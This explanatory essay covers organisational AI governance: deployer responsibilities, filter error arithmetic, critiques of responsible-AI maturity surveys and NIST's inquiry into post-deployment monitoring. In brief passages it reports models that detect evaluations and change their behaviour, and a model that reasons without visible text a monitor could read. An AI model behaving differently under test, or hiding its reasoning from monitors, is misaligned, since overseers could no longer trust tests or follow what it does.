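# What trustworthy AI requires beyond technical defences: deployment practice, organisational readiness and the demand for outside help

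## What technical defences do and what they leave to the organisation

Trustworthy AI is reliable, secure, fair, transparent, accountable and respectful of privacy, to a degree that outsiders can check. The companies that build AI models train them to decline harmful requests, put filters around them and test them before release. These technical defences remove many of the ways a system can fail, but the organisations that use the system have to do the rest of the work. A hospital or a bank, for example, has to decide where it will use an AI system, try the system on its own cases, monitor it after launch and withdraw it when it goes wrong.

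A widely used list of what the term demands is in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of a body called the High-Level Expert Group on AI. After more than 500 comments on a draft, the group settled on seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep control of the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, secure and reproducible, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
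3. Privacy and data governance.
4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.
6. Societal and environmental well-being.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it has harmed can get redress.

A filter or a round of safety training mainly addresses the second requirement, and even there people have to carry out the fallback plan. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, noted that all seven requirements describe the AI system and leave out the organisation that runs it. They added two dimensions, organisational governance (roles, structures and processes) and leadership and culture (including training and support from executives). The expert group turned its requirements into a checklist in 2020, but organisations fill it in themselves,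 so a completed list does not prove to an outsider that the requirements are met.

Developers, which build or train an AI model or system, share the work with deployers, which use the system in their own work or offer it to their customers. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. A "provider" develops a system, or has somebody develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for anything beyond personal, non-professional purposes. One company can be both. A bank that rents a language model, builds a customer chatbot on it and launches the chatbot under the bank's name is the chatbot's provider under the Act, even though it did not train the model. The Act also defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider sets out in its instructions and sales material. A developer can test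 a system for that purpose, but not for every use a customer will think of later.

### The main defences

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers most of the technical defences now in use. Some are applied while the developer trains the model, some while people use it, and some to its output afterwards.

- Data curation removes harmful material from the training data, so that the model does not learn dangerous skills from it.
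- Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer it towards helpful and harmless ones.
- Adversarial training uses attempted attacks, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), to make the model resist them.
- Unlearning algorithms suppress particular knowledge, for example about biological hazards, in a model that already has it.
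- Pre-release tests measure what a model can do and how it tends to behave; in "red teaming", testers attack it on purpose.
- Content filters check the requests going in and the answers coming out, and block the harmful ones.
- Monitors look for malicious users, or for signs of deception in a model's written reasoning or internal computations.
- Watermarks and provenance records help people to recognise AI-generated content once it is in circulation.

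The 2026 review rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse. But it reports that people can sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and that the success rate of attacks has been falling but is still fairly high. Developers therefore stack several defences, a strategy called defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on safeguards, compares these defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice is meant to cover.

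Suppose that a filter misses 1 harmful request in 1,000 and that 200,000 harmful requests reach it every day. It lets 200 through each day, or 73,000 a year. Somebody must find and handle these without the filter's help, because it has already classed them as harmless. If the service receives 20 million requests a day in all, the 200 are mixed in with 19.8 million ordinary ones, or about one in 99,000. A reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen requests a day from those the filter let through would find a harmful one about every three months. So the organisation needs more targeted ways to find them, such as user complaints or a second monitor, and staff with the time to follow up.

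A second filter may help less than its miss rate suggests. If it missed 1 in 10 harmful requests, and its misses were unrelated to the first filter's, the 200 would shrink to 20. But the 200 are not a random sample of harmful requests. Their wording got past one filter and may well get past another. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI practice could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object to the Swiss cheese picture because it treats failures as random.

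### Why a defence that passed its tests can fail in use

The figure of 1 in 1,000 was measured on a set of test requests. It holds for the deployer as long as the deployer's situation resembles the test, but that situation may differ for several reasons.

According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations of language models use isolated prompts with no information about the person asking, and the scores often fail to predict how safe a model will be in real use, which depends heavily on who is using it and for what. The same action can also do much more harm in one setting than in another, as participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which is less of a problem in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance.

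The deployer then changes the system. It writes its own instructions for the model, connects it to databases and software tools, gives it permissions, and sets the thresholds for alerts. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gives an early list of such choices, including how many copies run at once, how long a chain of actions the model can take, whether it can browse the web or execute code, and how closely the provider watches its outputs. Developers can adjust all of these to lower the risk after a bad test result, but a deployer can just as easily raise the risk by changing some of them after a good one. For example, if a model that drafts emails for a clerk to check is given permission to send them, it can disclose a medical record in a polite message to the wrong customer. A filter that looks for dangerous content isn't designed to stop that message.

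A case from aviation shows the danger of carrying test results from one setting to another. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner had already performed well in a military tanker. But it worked differently in the airliner in key respects, and nobody told the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and regulators grounded the whole fleet for well over a year.

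An AI system may change even if the organisation deploying it changes nothing. In aerospace, rail and nuclear power, engineers write a "safety case", a structured argument that a fixed configuration of a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that this is hard with AI because many applications run on another company's language model, and the application's owner has no control over updates to it.

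Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, surroundings or behaviour that makes earlier test results unreliable. In the filter example, suppose that the people sending harmful requests gradually learn new wording and the miss rate rises to 1 in 100. Now 2,000 harmful requests get through each day instead of 200. In the filter's own log, blocked requests fall from 199,800 to 198,000, a change of less than one per cent that could be mistaken for a small drop in traffic. A deployer will detect drift like this only if it measures the system in use by some means other than the failing defence.

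AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the announcement of the 2026 review, reports that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A good test result is weaker evidence for those models than it used to be, however closely the test imitates the deployer's conditions.

### Decisions that no defence can make

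Some questions have no technical answer at all, though technical evidence helps with each of them.

The organisation first has to decide whether to use the system. Test results can't settle this, because the answer depends on the alternative and on who would be harmed by a mistake. The organisation then needs to name a person who will answer for the system after the project team has moved on. Otherwise, nobody is responsible for dealing with the 200 missed requests, even though they affect everyone.

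Someone also has to decide what error rate is acceptable, and reducing one kind of error usually increases another. Suppose the invented filter wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 of the 19.8 million ordinary requests, which is 19,800 a day. A stricter setting would reduce the 200 misses but block more ordinary requests, and a looser one would do the opposite. An engineer can measure this tradeoff, but the organisation has to judge how much weight to give the people affected by each error. A children's education service and a security research firm would reasonably choose different settings.

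Last, somebody must have the authority to stop the system, and people must know who that is before anything goes wrong. An off switch is easy to build, but a person needs that authority to use it at short notice when the system earns money or a ward has come to rely on it.

### The system-safety view

Engineers in other fields developed the discipline of system safety in the twentieth century, as machines, software and the organisations around them became more complex. Nancy Leveson is its best-known figure, and *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her lessons to AI. The central claim is that safety is an emergent property, which means that it arises from the way technology, people and institutions interact, and nobody can find it by inspecting one part. This is why Leveson's first lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

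A well-designed system can stay safe even when some of its parts make errors. The policy brief *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives the example of weather prediction in aviation. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, but airlines update them with live measurements and train pilots for sudden changes, so a wrong forecast seldom causes an accident.

Technical defences are not sufficient because accidents can happen even when every part works as its makers intended. In May 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when the car, on its "Autopilot" setting, ran into a truck crossing the highway. US investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to detect a crossing truck, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long stretches, against Tesla's own guidance. The software worked as designed, but the driver had come to rely on it for more than it could do. Kroll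 and colleagues cite the case of a model that selected American patients for extra care. Its developers were alert to bias, but they used past healthcare spending to measure how ill patients were. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

Under Leveson's method, whoever controls a process must meet certain conditions to keep it safe, and Dobbe sets out four. The controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal that includes the limits it must not cross, a way to act on the process, feedback about the process's state, and an adequate model of how the process behaves. For the filter, these are an agreed ceiling on misses, a person who can restrict or shut down the service, a way to see what got through, and some understanding of the harm it does. The filter itself meets part of the second condition and very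 little of the others.

### The case for better models

Many people in AI think that most of the organisational burden exists because today's models are unreliable, and that it will shrink as they improve. There is evidence for this. The announcement of the 2026 review says that hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models produce, have become less common. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned", meaning roughly that they behave as their makers intend.

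Improving technical defences is important because it can leave organisations with fewer failures to handle. If a filter handling 200,000 requests a day missed 1 in 10,000, one person could read all 20 misses. When a developer fixes a fault in a model, it fixes it for every deployer at once, including those that would never have noticed it. A hospital committee cannot substitute for that. Dobbe grants that reliability was once a good proxy for safety, when most accidents came from broken components. Kroll and colleagues criticise technical fixes more bluntly but still consider good component-level results necessary.

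But other things rarely stay the same when a model improves. A better model attracts more use, and ten times the traffic brings the 20 misses back to 200. It also gets more permissions, so each remaining error can do more damage. Hubinger's essay mostly explains why Hubinger remains very worried about future models. Better models can also be harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

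The system-safety side also has a weakness, because its evidence is mostly retrospective. Investigators reconstruct an accident and find the ignored warning or the bad incentive, but they can seldom compare the organisation with others that behaved the same way and had no accident. That makes it hard to say how much harm a given organisational measure prevents. Dobbe's conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms seems to go further than such evidence allows. Kroll and colleagues also question the value of some organisational work. They class much model auditing and documentation as unvalidated ritual, carried out without considering how it leads to a safe outcome, and warn that monitoring after launch can become a way to push responsibility down to operators and users.

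## How many organisations run a full programme

Accident reports show what happens when organisational work goes wrong, but not how common good work is. Consultancies and researchers have tried to find out by surveying companies about their responsible-AI programmes. A programme is the set of roles, rules, checks and records an organisation uses to govern all its AI systems, not just one project.

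A widely repeated figure is that less than 1% of organisations have a full programme. It comes from the World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), a guide for company and government leaders produced with the consultancy Accenture. The figure is the share of surveyed companies whose own answers placed them in the top grade on one demanding scale. About one in five companies in the same survey had systematic measures in place. Other surveys give figures from 2% to about 30%, largely because their questions and thresholds differ.

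### Where "less than 1%" comes from

In its endnotes, the Forum credits research by Accenture and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and describes the academic paper on it as forthcoming. This research is easy to confuse with the survey by Reuel and colleagues, because both came from Stanford and Accenture and both produced a figure just under 1%. Reuel and colleagues surveyed 1,000 companies in early 2024, and 0.8% reached the top of a scale for practical safeguards. The Forum's figure comes from a later round with 1,500 companies and is based on a combined scale with four stages instead of five. Accenture's *From compliance to confidence* had already applied the combined scale to the 2024 answers, so the Forum could compare the two years.

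| Stage | 2024 (1,000 companies) | 2025 (1,500 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Efforts are ad hoc | 8% | 14% |
| 2. A strategy exists, but little of it is in practice | 78% | 67% |
| 3. Measures are systematically in place | 14% | 19% |
| 4. Everything is in operation, and the company anticipates new risks and involves outsiders | 0% | less than 1% |

The Forum highlights the rise in stage 3, but stage 1 also grew, from 8% to 14%. The second sample was 50% larger than the first, and a change in who answered could explain either increase.

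The Forum's rounded shares for each region imply that "less than 1%" is about 11 of the 1,500 companies: roughly five in Europe, three in Asia-Pacific and three in Latin America. Its shares by industry imply a few more. These numbers are too small for comparisons between regions to mean much. In the 2024 data, Latin American companies had the lowest average score for organisation and were the most likely to have no safeguard fully in place. A year later, 32% of them were in the top two stages, compared with 14% of North American companies. They may have improved very fast, but the sample included only 104 of them, and it seems at least as likely that the mix of companies changed.

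Stage 4 requires more than a complete, working programme. Companies at this stage, which Accenture calls "pioneers", shape new standards, engage with regulators and affected communities, push their AI suppliers to improve, and have a reputation as leaders in the field. Most companies can't be leaders at the same time, so few would reach this stage even if every programme improved. Accenture offers its own programme as an example of stage 3. It had a chief responsible AI officer, reported regularly to a board committee and had screened thousands of uses of AI in a year, but a company with such a programme would still be among the 99% that have not "fully operationalized" responsible AI.

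The 2025 results leave out companies that had no strategy for adopting AI, and Accenture's analysis of the 2024 answers leaves out those with no responsible-AI initiatives. Including these companies would lower the share in every stage except the first.

Articles that repeated the number left out some of these conditions. The Forum originally wrote that the few successful companies had put responsible AI into operation "in a comprehensive and anticipatory manner". Alleyne (2025), in *9 Guidelines on Advancing Transformative Responsible AI*, a news article about the guide, kept "comprehensive" but not "anticipatory". The World Economic Forum's *Businesses aren't prioritizing AI governance. Here's why that holds them back* left out both words and did not name the survey or the scale. A reader of that article would reasonably conclude that 99% of organisations lack a working programme, which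 the survey did not find.

### Who answered the 2024 survey

Reuel and colleagues published their questionnaire and scoring rules, so their survey round best shows how such numbers are produced. An outside firm recruited respondents through LinkedIn and partner organisations and offered them an incentive. Respondents had to be top executives, or heads of AI engineering who reported to one, and have some insight into their company's decisions on responsible AI. The questionnaire ended early for companies that had less than about $500 million in annual revenue, did not use AI, or both saw no AI risks and expected no AI regulation within five years. One thousand companies in about 20 countries completed it in February and March 2024.

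The recruiting firm screened out people who answered implausibly fast or gave the same answer throughout. Otherwise, the results rely on what executives reported about their own companies. In the conference version of the paper, Reuel and colleagues say that respondents saw a definition of responsible AI as designing, developing and deploying AI "with good intention". An executive could sincerely believe that a company with hardly any checks met this definition.

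Reuel and colleagues warn that respondents tend to give flattering answers, and that the executives who took part may differ from those who didn't. Both problems would probably raise the scores, so there is more reason to doubt the survey's high results than its low ones.

### Two scores with different marking

A maturity model is a scale for rating how fully an organisation has implemented a set of practices. Reuel and colleagues built one with two scores, each from 0 to 100. The organisational score covers how the company runs its programme, including support from senior leaders, division of responsibilities, risk management, monitoring and training. The operational score covers safeguards on the AI systems themselves, such as red teaming, tests of performance across demographic groups, output logs and plans for when a system fails. Both scores map onto the same five levels.

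| Level | Score | Organisational measures | Operational measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | 0 to 12.5 | No plans or processes | No action against known risks |
| 2. Assessing | 12.5 to 37.5 | The company is weighing its options | Few or no formal safeguards |
| 3. Determined | 37.5 to 62.5 | Basic governance exists | A few safeguards are fully in operation; most are ad hoc or new |
| 4. Managed | 62.5 to 87.5 | Comprehensive measures are spreading across the company | A wide range of safeguards is fully in operation |
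| 5. Optimized | 87.5 to 100 | Measures are established and forward-looking | Comprehensive safeguards, with continuous monitoring |

More companies reached level 5 on organisational measures (9%) than on operational measures (0.8%, or eight companies), and none reached it on both. The average operational score was around 35, and 7% of companies scored zero. Reuel and colleagues see a gap between planning and execution, and warn that companies may look better prepared than they are.

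Such a gap is plausible, but part of it comes from the scoring. In each of eight organisational areas, the executive picks one of five descriptions, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the score is the average. Four best answers and four second-best answers average exactly 87.5, the threshold. Each operational safeguard also has five possible answers: not applied, under assessment, used ad hoc, rolling out, and fully operationalised. The last scores 100 and the other four score 0.

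Suppose a company is still rolling out its risk-management framework, its monitoring plan and twenty safeguards. The framework earns 75 organisational points and the monitoring plan earns 50, but the safeguards earn no operational points. The two scores suggest that the company plans a great deal and does nothing, even though it reported the same stage of progress for everything.

The marking is generous in one respect. A company gets the full 100 points for answering "We require this measure to be implemented for all our relevant AI models/systems", even if its project teams don't follow the requirement.

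Because of choices like these, the same 1,000 sets of answers can support very different conclusions. Accenture reports that 76% of the companies had fully put their governance model into operation, up from 31% two years earlier, and that 70% had principles for responsible AI and 54% had turned them into policies. On its four-stage scale, 72% of companies were in the top two stages for organisation, but less than 7% were for operational safeguards. A writer could quote the 76% to show that companies are well prepared, or the 0.8% to show the opposite.

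### How overlooking a risk can raise the score

If a company's answers make 20 safeguards relevant to it and 7 of them are fully in operation, its operational score is 7 divided by 20, or 35 out of 100, which is close to the survey's average. Level 5, the top level, requires at least 87.5, so the company would need 18 safeguards in operation, because 17 give only 85. Every safeguard counts the same, so a missing carbon statement lowers the score as much as a missing fallback plan.

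The survey covers only safeguards against the risks the executive names at the start, so the number of relevant safeguards varies. The questionnaire lists 44 safeguards in eight groups, and the transparency group has only four. A company that names transparency as its only risk and has all four safeguards in operation scores 100. A company that names every risk scores 86 and misses the top level, even with 38 of the 44 safeguards.

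A rough calculation suggests that some of the eight companies at the top could be there because they named few risks. Suppose that each safeguard has a 35% chance of being fully in operation, independently of the others. A company with four relevant safeguards would then have a 1.5% chance of having all of them in operation, while one with 20 would have about a one in two million chance of having 18 or more. In real companies, safeguards are not independent, since a company that has adopted many is more likely to have adopted the next.

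Most companies named few of the 13 risks listed, with regional averages ranging from 4.2 in North America to 5.0 in Asia. Accenture thinks most companies underestimate their exposure. Across the whole sample, a company's operational score was on average about 0.65 points lower for each additional risk it named. Reuel and colleagues suggest that a larger number of risks is harder to manage. The same pattern would appear if some executives named only the risks their companies had already dealt with.

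The 0.8% figure partly understates adoption because it leaves out safeguards that are nearly in place. It also partly overstates adoption, because it counts a safeguard as in place if the company requires it, and because companies that consider fewer safeguards relevant can reach the threshold more easily. The averages do not show which effect is larger. The figure is best read as a sign that very few large companies will say, even when assessing themselves, that nearly all the safeguards they consider relevant are fully in force.

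### Other surveyors, other scales

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports newer results from a survey of about 500 organisations, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. McKinsey rated the organisations on four levels, and the average was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier. Only about 30% reached level three or higher in strategy, in governance and in the control of AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software tools rather than only producing text.

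The 2026 scale added the control of agents, so the two averages may not be quite comparable. This was one of the areas where organisations lagged, so adding it probably hid some of the improvement in the others.

The consultancy BCG, Infosys and Accenture measure companies on different scales, so the drop from BCG's figure for 2021 to Accenture's zero for 2024 does not show that full programmes became rarer. BCG sorted more than 1,000 large organisations into four stages and placed 21% of them in the top one, "leading". Infosys' *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential* says that 2% of companies meet the standard set by the Infosys index. Accenture's own comparisons over two years show increases. The share of companies whose top executives sponsor responsible AI rose from 50% to 79%, and the share with a risk-management framework fully in operation rose from 48% to 69%.

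A percentage from one of these surveys is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the top level requires. Changes across one surveyor's series are more informative, if the scale and the sample stay the same. Those changes suggest that programmes are spreading, but more slowly in practice than in policy documents.

### Who is in charge, and who has the skills

Organisations assign AI governance to different functions. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual statistical review, includes a 2024 McKinsey survey of 759 business leaders. Information security had the main responsibility in 21% of their organisations, data and analytics in 17%, and a dedicated AI governance role in 14%. In 9%, no part of the business was primarily responsible. MUFG (2026), summarising the next edition's survey, reports that technology, information security and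 compliance functions mostly handle AI governance.

Reuel and colleagues let companies give more than one answer to a similar question. About half had a team drawn from several disciplines, 46% had an AI ethics board or something like it, and 25% had a top executive whose job was responsible AI.

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, organisations with clear ownership, particularly through AI governance roles or internal audit and ethics teams, averaged 2.6 on a four-level scale, compared with 1.8 for those without a clearly accountable function. The difference is large, but governance is one of the five areas in the score, so having an owner may raise it almost by definition. Nor does the difference prove that appointing an owner improves the other areas, since an organisation that takes AI risks seriously is likely both to appoint an owner and to do the other work anyway.

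In the survey by Reuel and colleagues, 88% of respondents agreed that the companies that develop foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build), rather than the organisations that use them, would be responsible for mitigating all associated risks. But a developer cannot control how a customer sets up the system. Companies that acquire AI models also often do not check their suppliers thoroughly. According to Accenture, only 43% had robust purchasing measures, such as regulatory checks and third-party audits.

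Estimates of the skills shortage also depend on the question asked. About 20% of the companies in the 2024 survey said they had too few people with skills in AI security, technical risk mitigation, law or governance. The figure was 32% for human-centred design, which means designing a system around the people who will use it, for instance by making its limits clear to them. In McKinsey's survey, nearly 60% named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to responsible AI, up from about 50% the year before. Both results can be true because a company can have enough specialists while most of the staff who use AI don't know what to look out for. This matters because 72% of the companies in the 2024 survey expected employees and users to play a pivotal part in finding and reducing risks such as hallucinations and data breaches. Reuel and colleagues found that few companies gave employees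 continuing training for this.

### Do programmes pay off?

The surveys also link stronger programmes to better results. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, organisations that invested $25 million or more in responsible AI had higher maturity scores and were much more likely to credit AI with raising operating profit by over 5%. Accenture found that companies that spent more than 10% of their AI budget on responsible AI were twice as likely to be in the top two stages for operational safeguards. EY (2025) linked oversight committees and real-time monitoring to gains in revenue, cost savings and employee satisfaction.

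None of these comparisons separates cause from effect. A company that can spend $25 million on governance can also afford better engineers, data and managers. In Stanford HAI's figures, the largest investments come mainly from the largest firms. To isolate the effect of a programme, a researcher would have to compare similar companies before and after some of them adopted one.

Some of the reported benefits are opinions about what could happen. A chart in PwC (2025), titled "Business outcomes enabled by Responsible AI", shows what 310 business leaders in the United States thought were the biggest benefits organisations "can gain".

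There is less evidence on whether responsible-AI programmes reduce harm than on whether they raise revenue. In the 2024 survey in Stanford HAI's review, respondents whose organisations had responsible-AI policies chose the policies' effects from a list. Improved business operations was the most common choice, at 42%, followed by greater customer trust, at 34%. Only 22% reported a decrease in incidents, and 17% saw no significant effect. Because 89% of the organisations in the survey had had no incident in the past year, most had little to reduce, so the 22% does not show that the policies failed. Still, the benefit companies reported most often is not the one that matters most to patients or customers.

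The 2024 survey's result on regulation should not carry much weight until somebody has checked how the answers were coded. Reuel and colleagues report that companies with more exposure to AI regulation had lower scores of both kinds, and suggest that regulation may complicate the work. But the questionnaire numbered the possible answers from 1, for companies already subject to regulation, to 4, for those that expected none, with 5 for "unsure". If the analysis used these numbers unchanged, its negative coefficient means that companies already under regulation, or expecting it soon, scored higher.

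### What companies put on the public record

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) analyses the public disclosures of 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, rather than executives' survey answers. According to a summary by Altiorem, a research library, only 13% align their AI strategy with a formal framework. That is at most about 390 companies, and fewer if the 13% is a share only of those that have published a strategy. Few of the companies showed adequate protection for workers, assessments of ethical impact, or oversight of training data.

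(The summary contains another 13%, which is easy to mistake for this one. It is the share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, that have a director with AI expertise.)

In the 2024 survey of executives, by contrast, 70% of companies said they had principles and 54% said they had policies. But the two methods measure different things. A company may have a strict internal policy but not publish it, perhaps because its lawyers worry that customers will hold the company to it, or it may follow a framework of its own that matches no formal one. The samples also differ, since the survey included only companies with large revenues and an interest in AI, while the disclosure study did not depend on companies' willingness to respond. A lack of public disclosure is therefore weak evidence that a company has no programme.

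The disclosure study is better evidence about trustworthiness. A hospital choosing between two suppliers, or an applicant whom a bank's model has turned down, cannot read an internal policy. If trustworthy AI has to be accountable in ways outsiders can check, an unpublished programme meets only part of the requirement, however good it is. Publishing is not enough either, because a company can publish a policy that its staff ignore. The study gives a rough upper limit on how many of these companies an outsider could assess against a formal framework from public documents.

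### How often things go wrong

The surveys differ even more on incidents. About 8% of the organisations in McKinsey's 2026 survey reported one, roughly the same share as before. Infosys found that 95% of companies had experienced AI-related incidents within two years. EY reported that nearly all organisations had suffered financial losses, from causes including compliance failures, setbacks to sustainability goals and biased outputs.

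The longer period explains little of the difference. If a random 8% of organisations had an incident each year, about 15% would have at least one in two years. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what counts as an incident and who answers.

For McKinsey's 2024 round, Stanford HAI gives the definition, which comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An incident is an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

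- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Infosys counts events ranging from regulatory noncompliance to privacy violations and security breaches. If a company registered an AI tool with a regulator two weeks late, Infosys could count that as noncompliance, but it would normally not be an incident under the OECD definition, because nobody's health, property or rights suffered. Large companies break minor rules often enough that a rate near 100% is not surprising. Infosys also reports that 40% of decision-makers called the damage severe or extremely severe. This figure is more useful than the 95%, though it too depends on what each respondent considers "severe".

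The 8%, by contrast, is probably too low, because it includes only incidents that the organisation noticed and the respondent knew about. An organisation that does not monitor its systems after launch may report no incidents for the year because it missed them. Better monitoring can raise a company's reported incident count while making its customers safer, so incident rates from surveys are a poor test of whether programmes work.

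Even if the low rate is right, most incidents probably never reach the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases from around the world. The 8% in the 2024 survey corresponds to about 61 organisations. Of these, 42% reported one or two incidents in the year, 30% three to five, 13% six to nine and 11% ten or more. Taking the lowest number in each range gives about 190 incidents, while the database recorded 233 for the whole of 2024. The two counts do not use identical definitions, but 61 organisations could hardly account for so large a share of the world's incidents.

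McKinsey also reports that confidence in incident response has fallen. Almost 60% of respondents who had experienced an incident held "satisfactory or negative" views of their organisation's response. That is only about 24 people, if 8% of 500 organisations had incidents and one person answered for each, and it includes those who found the response satisfactory.

### What the surveyors' interests do to the evidence

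Accenture, McKinsey, BCG, PwC, EY and Infosys all sell help with AI governance. Reporting that almost no company is ready, and that readiness raises profits, can help them win clients. This is a reason to distrust the parts of a survey where the firm running it had the most freedom, such as the requirements for the top level, the choice of headline, and any suggestion that spending on governance causes growth. Accenture's report, for example, gives executives' guess that a company's AI-related revenue would rise by 18% if it became a "pioneer". No company in the survey had reached that stage at the time, so the executives could not have based this figure on their own companies' results.

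The answers can still be used despite the surveyors' commercial interest. Some do little for sales, including McKinsey's steady 8% incident rate and Accenture's finding that 72% of companies were already in the top two stages for organisation. Surveyors with similar interests also reached very different results, which suggests that the design of the scale affects the results more than the motive does. The 2024 survey deserves more trust than the others because Reuel and colleagues published the questions, the scoring rules and the limits of the sample, so anyone can see what the 0.8% means.

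A national statistics office could run a better survey by drawing organisations at random from a business register, including small companies and public bodies, and requiring them to answer. It could also ask specific questions, such as whether anyone had tested the most important AI system on the organisation's own cases in the past year, and who had the authority to switch it off. A second employee could confirm or correct the answers, which is not possible when an executive rates the company as "managed" or "optimized".

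## What to watch after launch: the NIST inquiry

Surveys of executives can show how many companies say they monitor their AI systems, but not what makes monitoring difficult. In spring 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government agency for measurement and technical standards, asked people who do this work or study it what the difficulties are. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) reports their answers. The participants agreed that monitoring after launch is necessary, but many did not know what to measure, which methods to trust, or what to do when a measurement looked wrong.

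Post-deployment monitoring here means any measurement of an AI system once it is in at least partial working use. It can be continuous, like a log of response times, or occasional, like a yearly study of how staff use a tool.

### How NIST collected the answers

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One of the first two had 33 federal officials and the other had 26 invited outside experts, while the third had 157 participants. In all, about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part, though the three counts add up to 216 and an appendix gives the total as over 250. The team also reviewed 87 papers that either described real cases of monitoring or improved the methods for it. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

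Rao and colleagues collected opinions but did not test any way of monitoring, and AI 800-4 sets no standard for organisations to meet. In its announcement, *New Report*, NIST describes the main contribution as documenting challenges and experts' views. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. They are also anonymous, so a reader can't tell whether a complaint came from a large bank or a doctoral student. At the largest workshop, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI, though they could choose more than one role.

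The questions also encouraged complaints. In the small workshops, only one of the six questions was about what organisations monitor today, and it also covered gaps. AI 800-4 is therefore good evidence that certain problems exist, but weak evidence of how common they are.

### Six kinds of monitoring, and one assistant

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds, and an invented example shows how they differ. An online furniture shop builds a customer-service assistant on a rented language model. The assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, mostly about deliveries and returns, and can give refunds of up to $50 without approval. For each kind of monitoring, the shop needs a signal to measure, a threshold at which somebody responds, an owner and an action agreed in advance. The questions in the first column are NIST's, slightly shortened, and the rest is invented.

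| Kind of monitoring | Signal | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: does the system still work as intended? | Wrong answers in a weekly sample of 400 conversations | More than 16 (at launch, about 8) | Product manager | Correct the assistant's instructions or return to the previous version |
| Operations: is the service consistent? | Replies that fail or take over 10 seconds | 1% in any hour | Engineer on duty | Switch to a backup or send customers to staff |
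| Human factors: is it transparent and good for the people using it? | Customers who come back within 14 days about a "solved" problem | 15% | Head of customer service | Read the conversations, call some customers and change the wording |
| Security: is it safe from attack and misuse? | Refunds per 1,000 conversations | Twice the usual daily rate | Security lead | Suspend the assistant's permission to give refunds |
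| Compliance: does it follow laws and policies? | Full card numbers in stored conversations | One | Privacy officer | Delete them, find the cause and notify the regulator if the law requires it |
| Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing? | Gap in solved problems between customers who write in English and those who don't | 5 percentage points over three months | Chief operating officer | Send the affected customers to staff and decide whether to keep the assistant for them |

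Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, but nobody updates the document the assistant answers from. The assistant keeps promising 60 days. Its replies are as fast as ever, so the engineer on duty sees a normal week. The reviewers who read the weekly sample will notice the mistake only if somebody has told them about the new policy. Customers don't notice, because the answer is polite and the one they were hoping for. Some of them come back two weeks later, after the warehouse has refused their sofa, and the human-factors signal rises.

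Then word spreads that anyone who complains about a refused return gets $50, and people who never bought a sofa start to complain too. Refunds double, which is a matter for the security lead. A few angry customers paste their card details into the chat, giving the privacy officer a problem too. Over the next three months, customers who write fluent English argue their way to a refund more often than others do, but no single conversation shows this. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work on how a harm spread over thousands of people may be impossible to see in any one case.

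One outdated document can therefore set off five of the six signals at different times, and different people are responsible for them. If the shop had only the operations signal, usually the easiest to set up, it would have seen nothing. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. Whether the shop files a false refund under security or functionality matters little, as long as somebody is watching for it.

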